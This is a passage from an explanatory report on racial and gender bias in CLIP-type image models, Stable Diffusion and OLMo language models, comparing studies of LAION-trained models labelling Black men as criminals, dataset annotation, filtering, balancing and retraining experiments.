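The model trained on the larger LAION dataset labelled 72 of 93 Black men as criminals, compared with 13 for the model trained on the smaller one. It also scored higher on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, with 75.4 percent accuracy compared with 73.9, so a developer who checked only that score would have chosen the model that labelled far more Black men as criminals.

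The researchers also examined how such a model would filter the next dataset. For some portraits of Black people, the similarity to "a photo of a criminal" was below the 0.28 cutoff in the LAION-400M model and above it in the LAION-2B-en model. If those portraits had appeared online with that caption, the first model would have excluded the pairs and the second would have included them.

### Smaller models moved the other way

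In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 14 OpenCLIP models, including two smaller designs with about 150 million parameters each. The table shows the share of men the models labelled as criminals.

| Model and training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 89.0% | 84.1% | 62.6% | 41.8% |
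| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B-en | 49.5% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 99.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B-en | 79.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 12.4% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B-en | 77.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 28.8% |

(The 12.4 percent for Black men differs from the 14 percent in the first study, apparently because the second one combined two versions of the model saved at slightly different points in training.)

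The larger dataset made the two smaller models less likely to label men as criminals and the large model much more likely to do so, so the general claim that more data makes these models worse does not hold for this label. In all six rows, Black men received the criminal label more often than any other group of men.

The overall rate and the gap between groups can also move in opposite directions. With the larger dataset, ViT-B/32 labelled fewer men of every group as criminals, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points. In ViT-L/14 the gap grew from 4 to 16 points. The rate for Black men rose by much more than that, but the rate for white men also rose steeply. In ViT-B/16 the gap narrowed slightly, from 26 to 23 points.

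For Black men, the change in ViT-L/14 was mostly from "suspicious person" to "criminal". "Suspicious person" fell by 65 points, while "human being" rose by about one. The drop in "human being" across all faces came mainly from women. That label fell by 56 points for white women and 41 for Latina women, but rose by 50 for Asian men.

The animal labels became rarer with more data, but their rates were already close to zero, and the largest drop for any group was less than two points.

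### Did hateful captions cause the labels?

Neither study trained a model without the hateful captions, so neither can show that the captions caused the labels. The test also makes the results hard to interpret. It offered no label such as "man" or "woman", and few people would describe a portrait as "a photo of a human being". A model that picked labels at random would choose "human being" for 12.5 percent of the faces, not far from the 9.4 to 18.6 percent in the first study. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or using another model, could easily reverse the results.

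Differences in training, unlike the forced choice, might explain why two versions of the same model answered the same question so differently. The LAION-400M version of ViT-L/14 processed about 13 billion examples, counting repeats, and the LAION-2B-en version about 32 billion. The number of pairs in each batch may also have differed. The researchers say such factors probably influenced the results, but they still attribute the worse bias directly to the larger dataset. A fairer test would train both versions for the same number of steps with the same settings.

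The two datasets also differ in more than hateful text, because the looser filter let in many captions that fit their images less well, whatever their tone. The increase in hateful captions, about four in every 10,000, is small compared with the change in the labels. The smaller models were trained on the same captions, but their results moved in the opposite direction. The captions could still have contributed, because a large model can learn rare patterns that a small one misses, but their effect isn't simple.

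A model could also learn to associate Black men with crime from captions that no hate detector would flag. Local news sites publish police photographs with plain descriptions of the charges. If those photographs show Black men more often than other pictures do, CLIP will learn the association from them. Counting crime words in captions by group would therefore be more informative here than a hate score, and the labels in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) help with that count.

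Face shape may also matter. In a preliminary check, Birhane and colleagues found that the "criminal" label correlated strongly with the width of a face relative to its height and with prominent cheekbones. They warn that such models could revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features.

Retraining the model without the flagged captions, alongside a control version as in the BabyLM experiment, could largely settle whether those captions affect the labels it gives to faces. Training another version without ordinary crime reports would test whether those reports affect the labels instead.

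### DataComp's filtered captions and blurred faces

DataComp, a project for comparing image–text datasets, did remove toxic captions. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) started with 16.8 billion image–text pairs from Common Crawl. They used Detoxify to drop pairs with obscene, sexual or threatening captions and another program to drop explicit images, which together removed about 19 percent of the pairs. They also blurred the faces they could detect. From a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, they selected the best 1.4 billion and trained a ViT-L/14 on them.

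The researchers then ran a version of OpenAI's face test on two large collections of portraits. The model chose an animal label for at most 0.2 percent of faces in any racial group. This is reassuring, but we can infer little from it about the benefit of removing toxic captions, because the LAION models also hardly ever chose those labels and LAION had no such filter.

Crime-related labels were much more common. The table gives the results for FairFace, one of the two collections, and for a second model whose training data also included four outside sources.

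| Group | Filtered data | With four added sources |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 8.6% | 30.9% |

With the filtered data, white people received a crime label more than five times as often as Black people, the reverse of the pattern in the LAION models. The available labels probably explain some of this. Gadre and colleagues, like OpenAI, included phrases such as "black woman" and "indian man" among the choices, so the model could choose a label unrelated to crime. People who write captions may mention that someone is Black more often than that someone is white. If so, "white man" would match a white man's portrait less closely than "black man" would match a Black man's, and "criminal" would outscore it more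 often.

The added sources raised the rate for five of the seven groups. One of them, RedCaps, consists of images and captions from 350 hand-picked subreddits. The others were two earlier web collections and stock photographs. These sources also contained unblurred faces, so the increase could come from the pictures, the captions or both. Gadre and colleagues did not train a model with blurred faces and unfiltered captions, which would have shown the effect of the text filter alone.

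### Robots and other systems built on CLIP

A wrong label matters more when another system acts on it. Birhane and colleagues describe a 2022 audit in which Hundt and colleagues tested CLIPort, a robot control model that relies on CLIP. The audit used portraits from the same face database and instructions with words such as "criminal", "doctor" and "homemaker", and found strong stereotypes about race and gender.

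A portrait doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime, so a system told to pick out the criminal should do nothing. But a system that picks the best match will always pick one, unless its developers give it a way to refuse. The eight-label test has the same flaw, and in a robot this flaw leads to a physical action.

Image search, content moderation and image generators also use CLIP-type models. In a search engine, the bias would affect which faces appear first. This can happen if the model scores some faces as slightly closer to the search term than others, even if it gives no one a wrong label.

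### Open vision models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies compared many more models, and most suggest that the choice of training data matters more than model size. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained with the same objective on 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. A larger image encoder reduced gender bias in OpenAI's models but increased gender and racial bias in the LAION ones. Al Sahili and colleagues concluded that bigger models and datasets are not automatically fairer, and that the source of the data matters most. They could not identify which captions made the difference because OpenAI's data is private.

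In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), the same three researchers tested four multilingual models in ten languages. One was SigLIP 2, a newer Google model whose developers had tried to reduce its bias. The results contradicted the idea that multilingual training makes image-text models fairer.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) adapted the word-vector test WEAT to images and captions and used it to measure how strongly 131 CLIP models linked different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset predicted the results, while the number of parameters and the number of training pairs did not. Models trained on CC12M, a small collection whose developers had replaced people's names with a generic word, had the lowest scores. Average effect sizes were 0.33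 higher for models trained on LAION and 0.61 higher for those trained on DFN, whose data a neural network had selected for quality.

DFN's result may overstate how much filtering for quality worsens bias, because the average also covers harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and a better model should score higher on those. When the tests paired pictures of faces with words, the average racial association went against the usual human stereotype. A model can therefore link Black faces with pleasant words on average and still assign them the label "criminal" when the other labels fit badly.

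Dataset size may still matter for subtler judgements. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examines 43 CLIP models and reports human-like impressions of whether a face looks trustworthy only in those trained on the largest dataset.

The most recent comparison, by Sarridis and colleagues, tests whether 194 open models, including SigLIP 2, rely on misleading clues. In one test, the model must judge whether a person's hair is blond. Models often get this wrong for blond men because they are rare in the data. In another test, the model must identify the type of car in a picture with a misleading background. The researchers scored each model on the group of pictures where it did worst.

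Models trained on a carefully selected dataset of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7 percent on the cars, compared with 54.1 percent for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Larger versions of the same model improved on ImageNet by an average of 2.6 points but scored 4.2 points lower on the cars. Newer models weren't reliably better. One version of SigLIP 2 scored 73.6 percent on the cars, while a version of its predecessor with lower ImageNet accuracy scored 86.4 percent.

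A version of DFN produced the best average on the hair test, although DFN had the highest bias scores in Ghate and colleagues' study. The same selection of captions can apparently help a model ignore a misleading clue while strengthening its associations between groups and pleasant or unpleasant things. To find out whether a dataset will lead to hostile labels for people, a developer has to test for those labels directly.

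All of these results concern open CLIP-type models. They don't show how a chatbot that accepts images would describe the 597 portraits. Its developers may have trained it to refuse to guess who is a criminal, which could keep an association from showing up in its answers to open-ended questions, as safety training does with text.

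## LAION-400M: how much of a model's gender bias its data predicts

Birhane and colleagues scored LAION's captions for hate but could not tell who appeared in the pictures, because the dataset had no labels for people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in the whole dataset and compared these labels with the behaviour of models trained on it or on similar data. Across thousands of words, the share of women in the pictures captioned with a word predicted much of the models' gender bias for that word. Other researchers have changed the data and retrained models, a better test of cause, and found that this removes only part of the bias.

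### Labels for 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues had a copy of about 376 million of the dataset's image–text pairs. A detection program found 277 million people in them and drew a box around each one. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

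To label gender, the researchers first had three vision-language models sort 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed (people of both genders in one box) and unclear. They then selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier to label the rest of the dataset. The classifier matched 97.2 percent of the labels in a test set made the same way, and 95 and 90 percent of the human labels in two other datasets.

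The researchers built a second classifier for seven categories of race or ethnicity. They found examples by searching captions for countries and other terms linked to each category, and again kept only those the three models agreed on. This classifier matched 87.4 percent of the labels in its test set, a smaller share than the gender classifier matched. People also often disagree when judging someone's race from a photograph.

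The labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify, and they include only two genders. About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women. White people made up about 28 percent, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had too little information for a race label.

### Crime words, sentiment and hate scores

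The researchers then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and checked who appeared in the matching pictures, leaving out images with mixed or unclear labels. They measured the relative change in each group's share:

Δ = (share of images with crime words − share of all images) / share of all images

If people from Ostley appear in 2 percent of all images but 5 percent of images with crime words, Δ = (5 − 2) / 2 = 1.5, which means they appear with crime words 150 percent more often than expected. The PMI is the logarithm of 1 + Δ, which is about 0.92 here.

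| Group, as perceived | Change in images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern therefore appeared about three times as often as expected. If men and women were equally common in the dataset, a 57 percent increase would mean that men appeared in about 79 percent of the images with crime words.

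A crime word in a caption is weak evidence that the caption is abusive. The list includes "thug" and "terrorist", but also "arrest", "suspect" and "prosecution", which reporters use without hostility, and "battery", which may mean a phone battery. The person in the picture could be a victim, a lawyer or a police officer. CLIP can still learn the association with crime from neutral captions.

The search for training examples may have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. If many of the pictures were news photographs of wars, the classifier may have learned to treat uniforms and weapons as signs of Middle Eastern ethnicity, and so applied that label to too many people in crime and war reports.

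The captions also differed in tone. VADER, a program that scores sentiment using rules and a word list, classified 33 percent of the non-neutral captions for men as negative, compared with 21 percent for women. The share was highest, at 40 percent, for people perceived as Middle Eastern. A trained sentiment classifier confirmed the difference between men and women.

Hate scores showed the opposite pattern for gender. Pysentimiento, the program Birhane and colleagues had used, was more likely to classify captions for women as hateful than captions for men at every threshold. This fits the program's focus on misogyny, and many of the high-scoring captions were sexually explicit. A filter based on these scores would remove a larger share of captions for women than for men.

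The researchers also had a vision-language model describe each person, then identified the topics most strongly associated with each group, as measured by PMI. These included basketball and assault for Black men, weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women. The model's stereotypes may have influenced its descriptions.

### Predicting a model's bias word by word

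Ghate and colleagues found that the training dataset predicts a CLIP model's bias, but datasets differ in so many ways that this does not show which differences matter. Girrbach and colleagues instead compared words within one dataset. They used 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appeared in at least 100 captions. They also tested 356 words from a list by Hamidieh and colleagues.

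They calculated two numbers for every word. The first describes the data. Among images whose caption contains the word and that show only women or only men, it is the share that show women. The second describes the model:

d = (mean similarity to images of women − mean similarity to images of men) / standard deviation over all the images

Suppose CLIP's similarity between "nurse" and a set of pictures averages 0.24 for pictures of women and 0.22 for pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d is 1, so the model associates the word more with women. A negative d would mean it associates the word more with men.

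They tested Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "a picture of a sailor". For each word, they generated images until 100 showed exactly one man or woman, or until they had made 500 attempts. They measured the model's bias as the share of women in those images, then fitted a straight line relating the bias in the data to the bias in the model across all the words.

| Model | Images used to measure bias | Correlation | R² |
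|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Faces | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | People in the Phase dataset | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CLIP | People in LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The results were similar for 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the list by Hamidieh and colleagues, probably because it contains more adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

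### What explained variance means

R² is the share of the variance in the models' bias that the line explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0.71 means that predicting CLIP's bias for each word from the share of women in the data gives 71 percent less squared error than guessing the average bias every time. The typical error falls by less, about 46 percent, because it is the square root of the squared error, and √0.29 is about 0.54.

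An R² of 0.71 describes variation across words, so it does not mean that 71 percent of the bias for "nurse" came from captions containing "nurse", or that balancing those captions would remove 71 percent of it. R² also would not change if a model's bias shifted toward men by the same amount for every word. Stable Diffusion, with an R² of about 0.64, often produced mostly men even for words whose captions usually accompany pictures of women.

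The fit is a correlation across words, so other features of the data could contribute to it. CLIP might learn that nurses are usually women partly from captions about hospitals that never use the word "nurse". The researchers say such indirect associations are a likely source of the bias that their counts do not explain. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points.

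The labels may also make the fit look slightly better than it is. The gender classifier is a CLIP-type model, so if it labels a mechanic with a hidden face as a man, the counts will share CLIP's bias. The effect is probably small, since the classifier's gender labels usually match people's. The counts also only approximate Stable Diffusion's training data, because they come from LAION-400M and the model was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

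The results for crime words were much weaker, and the counts did little to predict which words had the strongest bias. All of the 59 crime words common enough to test, except "felony", were more closely associated with men in both the data and CLIP. With so few words, nearly all leaning the same way, there was little variation for the counts to explain.

The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white. It doesn't establish whether crime-related captions led CLIP models to label Black men as criminals. The annotations show that LAION-400M already linked Black people with crime words, but the sharp rise in criminal labels came with LAION-2B-en. Comparing the two datasets would require the same annotations for LAION-2B-en.

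### When captions differ from prompts

Stable Diffusion can seem to exaggerate the bias in its data even when it reproduces it fairly accurately. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in LAION images and in Stable Diffusion's output for 62 occupations. They defined amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. For engineers, the training images were 25 percent female and the generated ones 10 percent, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points.

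But many captions in the training data mentioned gender, while the researchers' prompts never did. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For female mechanics, 68 percent of captions mentioned it, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. Of the engineer images whose captions did not mention gender, only 10 percent showed women, the same share as in the model's output.

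| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompts that do not mention gender | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. Much of that drop is expected, because a caption that mentions a woman usually produces an image of one. But amplification was only 2.05 points even for captions that did not mention gender.

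These averages leave out occupations where the training images mostly showed one gender and the generated images mostly showed the other. Girrbach and colleagues found many such reversals, so the low figures probably make Stable Diffusion's output seem closer to its training data than it is. Their own counts included captions that mention gender, which may explain some of the mismatch.

Gender bias in Stable Diffusion grew from version 1.5 to SDXL and then partly declined in version 3 Medium, according to *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the model. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share in US workforce figures. Because the comparison is with the workforce, it does not show whether the training images changed.

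### Balancing the data and retraining

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested causation more directly by training more than 150 CLIP models on original or balanced data. Their balancing algorithm removed about 10 percent of the image–text pairs so that men and women would be equally common and each occupation would appear equally often with each gender.

In one comparison, the researchers trained SigLIP, a CLIP-type model, on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. They showed each version a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the chances of choosing the man and choosing the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

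| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69 percent of the time. After balancing, this fell to 65 percent. The gaps shrank by 12 to 28 percent, so the skew in the data was a cause of the bias, but most of the bias remained after the skew was corrected. These reductions can't be compared directly with an R² of 0.71, since they come from a different dataset and describe only the most biased occupation.

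Indirect associations may explain part of the remaining bias. A model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like other machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore also balanced gender against related words such as "computer" and "briefcase". In their smaller experiments, this reduced the models' general tendency to prefer "man" for pictures unrelated to gender. But it also made balancing less effective for occupations, perhaps because the algorithm could not meet all the requirements at once. The SigLIP model in the table used these extra words, so balancing only the occupations might have worked better.

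A model's general preference for "man" depended mostly on the last data it processed, even if that was only the final 10 percent of training. Occupational stereotypes changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, whether it came first or last. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data is therefore a poor way to reduce them, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using it from the start. SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 percent with balanced data, so balancing did not have to make the model worse at other tasks.

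Developers can also add pictures instead of removing them. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make a male and a female version of each of 606,041 web images of people. They repainted faces and other visible skin, left clothes and backgrounds unchanged, and edited gendered words in the captions to match. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B CLIP model on such images made it recognise men and women more equally and preserved its ImageNet accuracy. This does not contradict the finding that fine-tuning does little about occupational stereotypes, because equal recognition is a different goal.

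### Counting and swapping words in text

Counts in text also predict the bias of base language models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues counted words for women and men in sentences from the Dolma corpus that mentioned any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than for men. The average split between the genders was about 75 to 25 in the corpus and 85 to 15 in text by OLMo 7B, a base model trained on Dolma. The model's figures for individual occupations correlated strongly with those in the corpus. Some of this apparent amplification could come from comparing sentences that mention gender with prompts that don't, as it did for Stable Diffusion.

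In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early versions of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and repeated part of their training on edited text. They first found professions for which the models did better on sentences with the stereotypical pronoun. Then they swapped the stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones in the next batch of training documents that mentioned those professions. Both models showed less bias after training on the edited batch than after training on the original, both for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. The experiment covered only a short period early in training, so the effect might fade later.

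The same researchers tested whether a model learns a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both names. When they replaced all such documents in a batch, the models learned fewer of the facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Co-occurrence in recent text was therefore one of several causes of learning. Earlier batches or indirect links between documents may account for the rest.

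Counts in the training data predict much less of a model's gender bias after post-training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to write about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's workers had been women, 76 percent of the final model's would be.

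The fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7 percent more words for women than for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues concluded that this surplus could not explain the shift. They had to give the base model a different kind of prompt, which may account for some of the first increase. The three later versions received the same prompts, so the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14 must have another cause.
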